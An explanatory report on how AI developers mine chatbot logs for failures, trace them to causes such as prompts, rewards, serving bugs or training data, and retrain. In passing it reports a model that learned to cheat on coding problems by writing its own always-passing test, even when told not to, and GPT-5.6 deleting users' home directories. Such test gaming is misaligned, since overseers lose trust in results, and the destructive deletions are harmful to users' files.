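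It also helps to compare failures with successes. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) tests several ways of finding patterns in a model's wrong answers. One method prompts GPT-4o to find what the wrong answers have in common, while another also supplies correct answers and prompts it to find how the two sets differ. Without the comparison, a model may pick out a feature common to all the data. If most Excel questions come from beginners, it could wrongly link the lost rows to beginners, even though they also received most of the good answers.

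### Clio and its successors

Anthropic's *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that clusters conversations without staff reading them. A model first extracts selected attributes from each conversation, such as its topic, while leaving out private details. The system turns these short texts into embeddings and clusters them with k-means. Another model names and summarises each cluster, and the system arranges the clusters in a hierarchy that analysts can explore on a map. The system discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts, and a model removes any whose summaries still contain private information.

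Clio could process 100,000 conversations for about $49. On almost 20,000 artificial conversations, it recovered the known topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. Finding failures is harder than recovering topics, because a cluster such as "writing Excel macros" would group a destructive macro with thousands of good ones.

Anthropic found some failures by comparing, for each cluster of conversations, the share that its safety classifiers flagged with a model's rating, from 1 to 5, of how concerning the conversations were. The two measurements generally agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, so large differences suggested possible errors. The classifiers wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, perhaps because CVs contain so much personal information. They also wrongly flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures, and often missed translations of sexually explicit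 text. Because the model's ratings served as the standard, this method would have missed any mistake that the model shared with the classifiers.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single extreme case, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. It also discards clusters below a minimum size. If the minimum were 50 conversations, a failure that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 would appear about 25 times in a sample of 250,000, and Clio would discard it even if it had grouped the cases perfectly. For safety investigations, Anthropic turned off this limit and let a small number of authorised staff trace results to individual accounts.

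Clio is now called Anthropic Insights. In a pilot that Anthropic reported in August 2026, researchers from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation group METR each used it to study about 250,000 conversations. They wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers saw only the resulting categories and totals. Stanford's researchers asked, among other things, where collaboration between people and AI breaks down. They found that friction was common but often productive, because it pushed people to clarify what they wanted. A frustrated message is therefore not always a sign of failure.

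The wording of a question can lead a model to report failures that did not happen. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), if researchers ask Claude to criticise a conversation in which it behaved well, it will find something to criticise, however small. If every conversation receives a criticism, even a harmless sample will produce clusters of problems. Anthropic recommends allowing an answer such as "nothing notable", or using a separate classifier to select the conversations first. The zero on Sheahan's severity scale serves a similar purpose. Cluster names can also be exaggerated, partly because the prompt that generates them slightly favours names that clearly describe harmful behaviour.

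A developer would normally catch such errors by reading some of the conversations in a cluster, but Anthropic Insights' privacy rules prevent this. Anthropic's own teams instead refine their questions over several weeks. The outside researchers tested theirs on WildChat, where they could read the conversations, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. Anthropic removed all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had distorted them.

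### What privacy puts out of reach

Developers cannot search every conversation. Sheahan used only conversations from people whose settings allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. OpenAI applied the same rule to the roughly 1.3 million conversations it used to simulate deployments. People who opt out may be more likely to discuss illness, legal trouble or confidential work, so failures in those areas could be more common than they appear in the searchable logs. Sampling more conversations from the remaining users would not correct this bias.

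Business traffic is often missing too. Anthropic's pilot excluded customers on its Team and Enterprise plans and those who connect their own software to Claude. Among users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the pilot included only individual subscribers who had agreed to let the company use their data to improve its models. A failure that appears mainly in hospital records or a bank's internal software may never enter the sample, so the developer has to rely on the customer to report it.

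Some business customers also have zero data retention agreements, under which the developer does not keep their conversations. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced a compromise that stores the data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls but still allows checks for misuse. Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers, after attacks that included the theft of companies' login details. Its stated purpose is to detect misuse, so it may do little to reveal ordinary mistakes such as the Excel macro.

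Removing identifying details can also remove the evidence of a failure. In one of Sheahan's cases, a user felt a strong earthquake and asked where its epicentre was. ChatGPT described a different earthquake, then responded several times that there was no evidence of a recent one in the user's area. The grader could see that ChatGPT's outdated sources did not match the user's account. If a privacy filter had deleted the place names, the mistake would have been much harder to recognise.

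Other failures are visible only across several conversations. Privacy restrictions limited Sharma and colleagues to one conversation at a time, so they could not follow a user who became more dependent on Claude over weeks, or check whether someone later regretted taking its advice.

Even these restrictions may not fully protect users. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) used a local copy of Clio to show that an outsider could sometimes make its summaries include private medical details from another person's conversation. Anthropic considers such an attack impractical, and auditors from Imperial College London could not identify any users in the data from its pilot. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit assumed too weak an attacker.

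The auditors linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Although this exposed no individual, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster. That should make the published summaries safer, but it will also hide more rare failures.

Researchers outside the companies can read public collections such as WildChat in full. But OpenAI cautions that people who chose to share their chats may have left out sensitive uses, and that people now use AI differently than when those chats were collected.

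## Tracing a failure to its cause

Failures with similar symptoms can have different causes. In August 2025, some people who wrote to Claude in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of its answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes this to misconfigured servers. That autumn, users of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, reported that it changed language partway through a sentence. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) traces this to a bug in the code that constrains which tokens the model can choose. While Anthropic was still training Claude Opus 4.6, early versions answered some English prompts in Russian. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) traces this to faulty training examples.

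Retraining could have fixed only the Russian answers. In the other two cases, a retrained model would have run on the same faulty software and produced the same errors. Developers therefore look for the cause before they build training data. The cause may be in the system prompt, a tool such as web search, the software that runs the model, the fine-tuning examples or a reward signal. Developers usually change one of these and keep the rest the same. For the Excel failure, a developer could replay the conversation without the system prompt. If ChatGPT still wrote code that deleted entire rows, the prompt would not be the cause.

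### The goblin investigation

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company responded by checking for particular verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few "goblins" and "gremlins" in the model's metaphors asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find these increases especially alarming and investigated further only a few months later, when GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase.

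This time the company split its traffic by personality, a setting that let users choose ChatGPT's style. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Nerdy responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. If the model had just picked up a trend from the internet, the mentions would have been spread more evenly across personalities.

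The split left two possible causes. Nerdy had its own system prompt, with instructions to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. OpenAI had also trained the model to adopt this personality, using a reward signal that scored how well it did so. The prompt could explain some whimsy, but it did not easily explain why mentions of goblins became more common with each new model, so OpenAI suspected the training.

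To check, the researchers used Codex to compare the scores of responses that the model had generated during reinforcement learning. They compared responses that mentioned goblins or gremlins with responses to the same task that didn't, because some tasks, such as writing a fantasy story, call for goblins anyway. The Nerdy reward was higher for the responses with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets. If mentioning creatures had no effect on the reward, the figure would have been about half.

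The 76.2% gives the direction of the effect but not its size. Responses that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways, and they may have scored higher for that playfulness rather than for the word. Training would make goblins more common in either case. To tell the two explanations apart, a developer could replace "goblin" with an ordinary word and rescore the response.

### How the habit spread

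The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but a third of the mentions came from other settings. OpenAI tracked the mentions during training and found that they increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. For example, if the rate with the prompt tripled from 2% to 6%, the rate without it might triple from 0.02% to 0.06%.

OpenAI attributes the problem to a feedback loop. The reward encouraged a playful style, and some of the rewarded responses mentioned goblins. The model then produced more such responses, and developers reused some of its output as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which reinforced the habit. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". The model had also started to overuse the words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", although most of its uses of "frog" were legitimate.

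Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, ran experiments inspired by this case on small open models. A model fine-tuned to mention goblins only under one system prompt did so in 63.8% of responses under that prompt and 0.4% under others. When they first trained the same habit without a system prompt and then did this fine-tuning, the figures were 72.8% and 68.0%. The first stage alone had produced goblins in 46.4% of responses under other prompts, so the second stage added about 22 percentage points there, compared with almost none when used alone.

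These results fit OpenAI's account. Once reused outputs make a habit part of the model's ordinary behaviour, encouraging it in one setting can strengthen it everywhere. But the evidence is indirect, because Zhao and colleagues taught the habit with examples, while OpenAI's Nerdy training used rewards.

They also tested a way to confine a habit to the setting in which the model learns it. The training minimises

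loss = task loss + KL(original model ‖ new model),

where the second term measures how far the new model's token probabilities have moved from the original's when there is no system prompt. One model learned to mention goblins under the common prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and also did so in 39.4% of responses under other prompts. With the added term, that share fell to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly, from 56.0% to 61.0%.

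### OpenAI's repairs and the limits of a prompt patch

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins and gremlins less often. To protect later models, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. That model mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had, although it never had a Nerdy setting.

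A company can return to an earlier model if a fault is serious enough, as OpenAI did after an update made GPT-4o flatter users. Talk of goblins was a less serious fault, so when employees noticed it while testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to the tool's prompt instead. The instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, forbids any talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are unambiguously relevant to the request.

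Such a patch works immediately but leaves the behavior in the model. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who wanted the goblin references back. A patch in one product also doesn't fix others. The ban appears twice in Codex's prompt of more than 3,500 words, according to TidBITS's *ChatGPT’s Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI’s Fixes* (2026). Yet in May 2026, the article's writer was using ChatGPT to prepare a presentation and received remarks such as "The spreadsheet goblin is still a goblin." The writer added a ban to ChatGPT's custom instructions.

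Even when the prompt includes the instruction, it may not override what the model has learned. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a small model until it accepted every harmful request in their test. With a system prompt telling it to refuse, it still accepted 26.2% of them, whereas it had accepted none before fine-tuning. In another experiment, reinforcement learning taught a model to cheat on programming problems by supplying its own test, which always passed. It cheated 49.8% of the time under the prompt used in training and 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to. A prompt patch is therefore best used as a stopgap until the developer can correct the training.

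### Faulty instructions and searches

If the system prompt caused the failure, changing it is the proper repair. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI blamed an update that had accidentally brought back outdated instructions for 16 hours. xAI's developers found the responsible lines through ablation, removing parts of the instructions and testing what changed. One line told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and another told it to keep its reply engaging, so it added hate speech to threads that were already full of it.

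Grok 4 soon used the name "MechaHitler" too, but for a different reason. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) explains that the model had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found a viral meme that called it that. When users asked for its opinion on controversial subjects, it often searched for Musk's posts on X, although its system prompt did not tell it to.

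Grok's log included its search queries, which made this cause easier to find. A developer with such a log can check whether the query, the search results or the final answer introduced the error. NVIDIA similarly found errors in how an assistant for its employees routed questions and worded search queries. xAI changed Grok's system prompt to require independent analysis. It also announced a fix to the underlying model, because the model had looked up Musk's views on its own.

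### Faults in the software that runs the model

The misplaced Thai and Chinese characters in Claude's answers came from one of three bugs that overlapped in August and September 2025. A configuration error on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips, sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that didn't belong in the answer. The error affected requests to three models for between four days and just over a week, until Anthropic reversed the configuration change.

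Another bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer conversations. It began on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8% of the model's requests. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic then made it worse, and it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people had a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing.

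The third bug affected how the software picks each token. On TPUs, different steps of the calculation used different numerical precision and could give different results for which token was most probable. The software sometimes dropped that token from consideration. Anthropic's engineers had worked around this in December 2024. In August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had solved the underlying problem. This exposed a second fault, in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. The method sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending on factors such as how many requests the chip was handling together and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic switched to an exact method, which was slightly less efficient.

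Anthropic's tests missed the decline that users described, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The test results also varied too much for a small decline to stand out. Each bug had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints looked like random variation. When complaints surged on 29 August, the engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's change in traffic distribution.

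Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading many of the faulty conversations unless users had submitted them as feedback. Reports with specific examples helped them tell the bugs apart. After they fixed the token bug for Claude Haiku 3.5, user complaints about Claude Opus 3 led them to reverse the change there too. Anthropic now plans to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users, because testing a correctly configured server cannot reveal that requests are going to the wrong one.

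### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar episode in spring 2026, when users complained that Claude Code had become less capable. The company's API, through which other developers' software uses the same models, was unaffected, so the cause had to be in Claude Code and related products.

Anthropic found three changes. On 4 March it had lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, because long thinking could make the program appear frozen. Results in internal tests had been only slightly worse, but users preferred the better answers, and Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April.

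A second change, on 26 March, was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning only once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the program delete it again at every later turn, and Claude gradually lost track of the reasons for its actions. Users reported forgetfulness and repetition. Some also reported reaching their usage limits too quickly. Anthropic believes the bug caused this too, because the repeated deletions stopped the program from reusing text it had already processed.

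The third change was itself a prompt patch. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write too much, so on 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more, and text between tool calls to 25 words. Several weeks of testing had found no harm. Engineers later ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One test showed a 3% drop in performance with the instruction in place, and they withdrew it on 20 April.

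The deletion bug had passed human and automated code reviews as well as several kinds of tests. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company. Finding it took more than a week. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use exactly the same version of Claude Code as the public. Anthropic says users made the repairs possible by sending feedback or posting reproducible examples.

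Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March but did not publish its explanation until late April. Fortune (2026) reports that by then several users said they had cancelled their subscriptions, and a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

### When there is no single cause

Some investigations find several small problems instead of one large one. In autumn 2025 users complained that Codex had become worse, although OpenAI saw no sign of this in its main product metrics or its employees' use. According to Tibo, the team made it possible to trace each report to the hardware that had produced the answer. The team also moved all employees to the public setup and removed more than 60 feature flags (switches that turn parts of the software on or off), which left fewer possible causes. A dedicated group then tested one hypothesis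 after another.

Older hardware gave slightly worse results, so OpenAI stopped using it. Performance also fell each time Codex summarised a long session to make room for new text, and more sessions were using this feature. The bug behind the language switching affected less than 0.25% of sessions. Other suspicions proved wrong. For example, the team found two extra newline characters in the text sent to the model but concluded that they made no difference.

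An investigation like this can still miss a fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine* (johnzfitch), a user describes reporting another fault in January 2026, with its cause and a way to reproduce it. By this account, the fault came from a security measure that had been in Codex since 1 October, before OpenAI published its findings.

A failure can also require two conditions at once. Willison (2026) reproduces a July 2026 statement in which OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux explained a handful of cases where GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. The model tried to redefine the location of the user's home directory to create a temporary one, then deleted the real one by mistake. Most cases occurred when users had given Codex full access to their computers without the usual protections. Better training could make the mistake rarer, and restricting access would limit the damage when it still happened.

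### Faulty training examples

The Russian answers from Claude Opus 4.6 did not depend on a server or a setting, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined the model's internal activity with a tool that translates it into text. In one conversation, the translations suggested that, even before the user mentioned vodka, the model had inferred that the user was really a Russian speaker. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In each of five conversations, the model switched to a different language, and signs of that language appeared well before the switch.

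The researchers suspected that someone had translated prompts into English for the training data but left the responses in the original language. They searched the data and found such pairs. They had to check because the tool often gets details wrong, and its translations are more reliable as a source of hypotheses than as evidence.

Other methods try to trace an unwanted response directly to the training examples that caused it. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) explains that existing methods struggle with large models because each example has a tiny effect spread over a vast number of parameters. It proposes looking for the connection in the model's internal activity instead. If a fault involves recognisable words or languages, a text search of the training data may be enough, as it was for the goblins.

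### Matching the repair to the cause

The table lists the patterns that suggest each type of cause. They don't prove it, because teams often deploy a new model and a new system prompt on the same day.

| Type of cause | Telltale pattern | Suitable repair |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The failure begins when the instructions change and stops when a particular line is missing | Remove or rewrite the line, then repeat the tests |
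| Search or other tool | The error is already in the query or the results | Correct the query, source or tool; retrain if the model keeps choosing bad searches |
| Serving software | The failure clusters by server, hardware or date, and the same prompt may work on another attempt | Reverse the change or correct the software |
| Product code and settings | The failure depends on the state of a session or its permissions, and the same model works normally elsewhere | Correct the code, restore the setting or restrict access |
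| Fine-tuning data | The failure occurs on every platform, and the training data contain matching examples | Correct or remove the examples and retrain |
| Reward signal | The behaviour grows during training, and responses that show it score higher | Change the reward, filter reused outputs and retrain; use a prompt patch in the meantime |

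## Turning collected cases into a retrained model

When developers trace a failure to the training data or the reward signal, they usually need new examples to fix it. They usually have to edit a logged conversation before using it as one. The Excel conversation, for instance, contains an ambiguous request, code that deleted entire rows and a complaint. A developer would cut it off after the request and add a better answer, such as asking what to delete. The complaint helps the developer write that answer but is left out of the example, because a model trained on the whole conversation could learn to delete the rows and then apologise.

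### Preparing the logs

Before annotation or training, Meta's developers filter conversations for privacy and safety. Nie and colleagues describe rules and models that search for high-risk identifiers. Language models can memorise training text, so a phone number left in the data could later appear in another user's chat. The safety filter can also remove conversations in which the chatbot wrote something dangerous, so examples of how to handle such conversations have to come from elsewhere. Meta adds a separate collection of internal safety data.

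To remove near-duplicates, a program clusters the prompts' embeddings and drops prompts that are very similar to others. If 50 people had run into the same destructive macro, this step might keep only a few of their conversations. Meta also adds examples of particular failures separately, which avoids this loss.

Finally, they balance the sample by language, region, purpose and conversation length, and by the quality and difficulty of the prompts. They either match the proportions in user traffic or set their own targets. To reach a target, each group's chance of selection has to change by

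weight = target share ÷ share in the logs.

If Hindi made up 2% of the logs and the target were 6%, Hindi prompts would need a weight of 3 and all others a weight of about 0.96. Tripling the share of a rare language therefore reduces the shares of the other languages only slightly.

Careful preparation of training data can matter a great deal. *Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale* (Celikik, Peleteiro Ramallo and Morales, 2026) describes a small model trained for the language-tutoring company Preply to mark correct and incorrect grammar in learners' sentences. The researchers drew 50,000 records from production at random and another 50,000 that seemed to have too many or too few labels. GPT-5.4 reviewed all the labels using hints from a grammar program, and a second program rejected labels that broke fixed rules. The researchers then added 90,000 synthetic sentences, many of them chosen to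 cover rare grammar and common mistakes, and removed every training sentence that also appeared in their tests.

On the harder of two tests, the model found 80.9% of the correct labels, compared with 40.9% for the same model trained on the raw labels. For the nine rarest grammar concepts, the figure rose from 21.1% to 66.9%. The comparison tests the whole procedure at once, so it doesn't show whether the new labels or the synthetic sentences helped more.

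### Finding a good response

Annotators rewrite some of the chatbot's poor responses, but they cannot write an answer to every prompt in a large training set. For the rest, Meta uses rejection sampling, which selects good responses from those that models generate. For each prompt, the procedure is:

1. Choose the most suitable model from a pool of candidates.
2. Have it generate k responses.
3. Score them with the reward model and take the highest-scoring one.
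4. Add the prompt and this response to the training set if the score reaches a threshold, and otherwise drop the prompt.

The pool includes versions with 405 billion parameters. Meta's live chatbots have only 70 billion, which makes them cheaper to run, but Meta can train them on the larger models' answers. The developers rebuild the training set for every new version, using the latest user traffic.

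Rejection sampling works less well for difficult prompts. If each response has a probability q of being good enough, the probability that at least one of k responses is good enough is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. With 16 responses, this is 81% when q is 10%, but only 15% when q is 1%. Rejection sampling therefore tends to drop the prompts that the models handle worst, and annotators' rewrites are most useful for these prompts.

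Selecting the highest-scoring responses for training can also reinforce errors in the reward model. Meta's reward model was biased towards English responses to Hindi prompts, so the highest-scoring response could easily be in the wrong language. To catch simpler biases, the developers compare accepted responses with rejected ones. If the accepted ones use emojis or a particular stock phrase far more often, the next model is likely to overuse them.

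### Choosing prompts for reinforcement learning

Meta trains its chatbots with supervised fine-tuning, then a small round of DPO, then reinforcement learning. The prompts for reinforcement learning should be the ones the model can learn most from. A common method is to pick the prompts whose responses have the lowest average reward score, but when Meta's developers tried this, role-play and romantic conversations appeared among the selected prompts four times as often as they should have.

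The cause was that the reward model gave systematically lower scores in longer conversations. Nothing in its training prevents this. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, and adding a constant c to both scores changes nothing:

(r₁ + c) − (r₂ + c) = r₁ − r₂.

The scores can therefore rank responses to one prompt correctly even if they are too low on average. A low average may mean that the conversation is long rather than difficult.

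Meta's developers instead looked for prompts whose responses varied widely in score. Suppose four responses to a romantic prompt score −2.1, −2.0, −2.0 and −1.9, and four responses to a second prompt score −1, 0, 2 and 3. The romantic prompt has a lower average (−2 compared with 1), but its scores also have a much lower variance (0.005 compared with 2.5). The model's responses to the second prompt are sometimes good and sometimes poor, so training can make the good ones more frequent.

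This also suits the training method Meta adopted, a variant of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Standard GRPO compares each response's score with the average for the same prompt. If the scores are nearly equal, the comparison mostly reflects random errors in the reward model. In an A/B test, GRPO raised engagement breadth by 1.5% compared with Meta's previous method, online DPO.

Selecting prompts by variance can miss consistent failures. If a chatbot answered a Hindi prompt in English every time, its responses might all score low, and the method would not select that prompt. Nie and colleagues write elsewhere in their report that they also selected prompts with low scores, which could catch such cases. High variance can also come from a reward model that scores similar responses inconsistently. The researchers cite the excess of role-play to justify selecting by variance, but they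 do not report an A/B test of the method.

They tested how recent the prompts should be by training two copies of the same model, one on prompts from the latest chatbot's traffic and the other on prompts from earlier versions' traffic. In an A/B test, the model trained on the latest prompts had 10.6% more engagement depth and 1.6% more engagement breadth.

The likely explanation is that old prompts contain messages from an old chatbot, with habits that the current one may have lost. Each prompt is a fixed piece of a real conversation, and the model being trained writes only the next message, so old prompts prepare it for conversations that its users no longer have. People's interests also change over time, and the test cannot separate the two effects. A developer may still need old prompts to fix a rare failure, though, because the latest traffic may contain hardly any examples.

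### Three repairs at Meta

Meta's developers describe three corner cases in which they combined several of these techniques.

One failure was the loop in which the chatbot repeated itself until it reached the length limit. The developers used response length in tokens to find prompts that set off these loops. They also changed both forms of DPO to ignore the marker that ends a response. Nie and colleagues do not say why, but DPO lowers the probability of a rejected response, including its end marker, which could make the model less likely to stop. In reinforcement learning, they added a penalty for long responses. Together, these changes produced the 57.8% fall in loops in live traffic.

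The chatbot also overused certain phrases. "OMG" appeared in 4.14% of cases, "LOL" in 3.3% and "mind blown" in 3.2%, and it often used the same wording for refusals. Of its Markdown, the markup that produces bold text and lists, 37% was unclosed or broken. An experiment with emojis suggested that these problems came from something other than the reward model. The developers removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so emojis could not raise the score. Over 120 training steps, the average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48.

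A language model tends to continue in the style of the conversation so far, including its own earlier messages. The developers therefore wrote a program that removed some or all of the repetitive phrases and corrected the Markdown in the examples for supervised fine-tuning and the prompts for reinforcement learning. This produced the 60% fall in repetitive phrases in live traffic.

The third repair addressed the English replies to users who wrote in Hindi, and unrequested English translations. The developers collected failures from live traffic and used them to build examples for supervised fine-tuning and DPO. They also gathered extra comparisons to correct the reward model's preference for English, because reinforcement learning could otherwise have undone the repair. On difficult test prompts, replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%, and unrequested translations fell from 64.4%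 to 1.1%.

The results are not directly comparable, because the Hindi figures come from a special test and the others from live traffic. The developers also made several changes for each repair and published only their combined effect, so another company could not tell from these figures which change to copy first.

### Deciding which corrections to trust

Logs contain misleading examples as well as useful ones. *Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent from Fastino Labs that repairs small language models using their logged failures. To test it, the researchers altered mathematics problems, some in ways that real users might and others in ways that made the recorded answer wrong. A typing error does no harm because the answer stays the same. But if "bought" becomes "didn't buy" and the recorded answer still assumes a purchase, a model that trains on the example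 learns faulty arithmetic.

They then simulated three batches of logs, in which 15%, 25% and 40% of the examples were harmful. A model retrained on everything fell from 71.6% accuracy to 62.6% after the first batch and finished at 64.7%. Pioneer Agent left out the harmful examples, and its model rose from 75.9% to 81.2%. The setup favoured the agent, which could try twice per batch and keep the old model if the new one was worse. The other method had one attempt, and about 30% of its noisy failures had no correction, so the model trained on its own wrong answers in those cases.

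In a fairer experiment, every method received perfect corrections. Accuracy was 64.4% after training on everything, 71.2% after training only on clean examples, and 72.2% after training on Pioneer Agent's selection. The test had 572 problems, so the agent's lead over clean data was about six problems and could be due to chance. Most of the benefit therefore came from leaving out harmful examples, and the logged failures added little.

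Corrections from experienced staff are more reliable, but developers still have to choose among them. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Airbnb collected feedback from 40 customer support workers in the United States as they answered customers. For each message, the system searched the company's documents and suggested two replies. The workers chose the better one, recorded whether they used it and why, rated the documents it drew on, and named any that were missing. They annotated more than 5,000 cases, about 11 per worker per day, without falling behind colleagues who didn't annotate.

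Airbnb had previously collected such judgements after the fact, mostly in spreadsheets, and needed three months to update its models. The new system reduced this to weeks. On Airbnb's helpfulness scale, the original model scored 0.658, a model trained on the old kind of annotations scored 0.691, and one trained on the new kind scored 0.713. The old annotations alone gave more than half of the total improvement.

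The model's helpfulness and citation accuracy depended on which replies the developers trained it on. Training on all the replies that workers clearly preferred raised helpfulness from 0.694 to 0.766 but lowered the citation score from 0.123 to 0.109. This score is the number of documents cited by both the model and a person, divided by the number cited by either. Training only on the preferred replies that workers had also used raised helpfulness less, to 0.718, but increased the citation score to 0.137. Workers may prefer a reply because it reads well, but they have more reason to check it before sending it to a customer.

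Airbnb also used a grader to remove annotations that conflicted with the instructions or with what the worker had done. It discarded 14.3% of the examples for the search models and 34.5% of those for the model that writes replies. The share of relevant documents among the top 75 search results rose from 67.0% to 70.8%, and the citation score rose from 0.112 to 0.131. Discarding a third of the reply model's examples did not significantly change helpfulness or factual correctness.

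Ordinary users' complaints are harder to judge, because a surprising complaint may be a valuable lesson or a mistake. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called UNO that treats the two differently. A model turns each complaint into short rules, such as avoiding technical language in a news report, and rewrites the answer to follow them. UNO then groups similar cases and has the original model predict the rules from the request alone. If the predictions are close to the rules from the complaints, those rules are probably sound, and UNO trains an add-on to the model that answers such requests directly. It keeps the add-on only if a grader finds that the add-on's answers follow the rules better than the original model's.

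If the predictions are far off, or the add-on fails this check, UNO instead trains a critic to suggest changes to a draft, which the original model then revises. If the critic learns something wrong, the result is a bad suggestion that the model may not follow, rather than a change to how the model writes every answer.

Wang and colleagues tested UNO with two small models on four kinds of task. It beat the original model in all eight comparisons. Simply fine-tuning the models on the same data, with either supervised examples or DPO, did worse than the original model in 10 of 16 comparisons. Most of this evidence comes from simulated users, who may complain more clearly than real ones. UNO also did best on a set of real conversations, but a reward model scored those results.

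Much of UNO's gain came from the more reliable lessons. On tasks with short requests and long answers, one model scored 74.4 before training and 77.1 after training with UNO. It still scored 76.4 when UNO ran without the critic and skipped the doubtful groups. A developer looking for rare failures cannot skip those groups so easily, because complaints are most valuable when they reveal errors the model could not have found on its own.

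### Mixing repairs with ordinary examples

Training a model only on corrections can cause harm, even if the corrections are sound. For example, the model may learn to question every deletion. Pioneer Agent therefore combines three kinds of training data. The table shows its usual proportions applied to the Excel failure.

| Material | Share of training set | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected failures | 40–60% | "Delete the old data": ask whether to clear the cells or remove the rows |
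| Hard negatives | 25–35% | "Remove rows 5 to 9 completely": write the code without asking |
| Replayed examples | 10–20% | A request for a chart from the previous training set |

Hard negatives are requests that closely resemble the failures but need a different answer, so they teach the model when not to apply the new behaviour. Atreja and colleagues aim to include one with every difficult correction. Replay protects skills unrelated to the repair. The agent also keeps any label from appearing more than three times as often as another, and matches the length of the examples to that of the failed requests.

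The agent starts each round from the original base model, so developers can undo a bad round by going back to the previous dataset. But it replays only about 10–20% of the earlier training examples, and the new model is not trained on the rest. The agent promotes a new model only if it scores at least 96% on the collected failures and makes no more than two new errors on a regression set. The agent can lower the 96% target if it decides that training cannot fix the remaining failures.

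In one trial, a small model sorted 2,999 requests into 30 categories and got 453 wrong. The agent found that the model often confused requests to translate something with requests to change the language setting. The model also labeled nearly all the misclassified questions about flight status as questions about the time of day, apparently because both can begin with "how long". The agent built 1,254 training examples, and retraining the model on them fixed 450 of the 453 failures and caused one new error among 198 requests that the old model had handled correctly.

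The paper describes this as an improvement from 84.9% to 99.3%, but the first figure is the share of all requests that the old model got right, while the second is the share of the old model's failures that the new model corrected. The corrections in the training set came from those same failures, so the new model may have partly memorised the answers. When the agent added 17 more examples to fix two of the remaining errors, the share of failures corrected fell to 98.5%, and the agent went back to the previous version.

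Similarly, adding examples of spam helped a spam filter catch more of it, but the filter then flagged harmless messages, so the agent had to add examples of those too. After three rounds and only 55 new examples, the filter's F1 score had risen from 0.983 to 0.997.

Replay also helps when a company adds new data to an existing model. At Airbnb, Zhao and colleagues found that training on old and new annotations together, rather than on new ones alone, improved the precision of the top eight search results by 8% on old cases. It also improved precision by 4% on recent cases, which the new data should have covered best.

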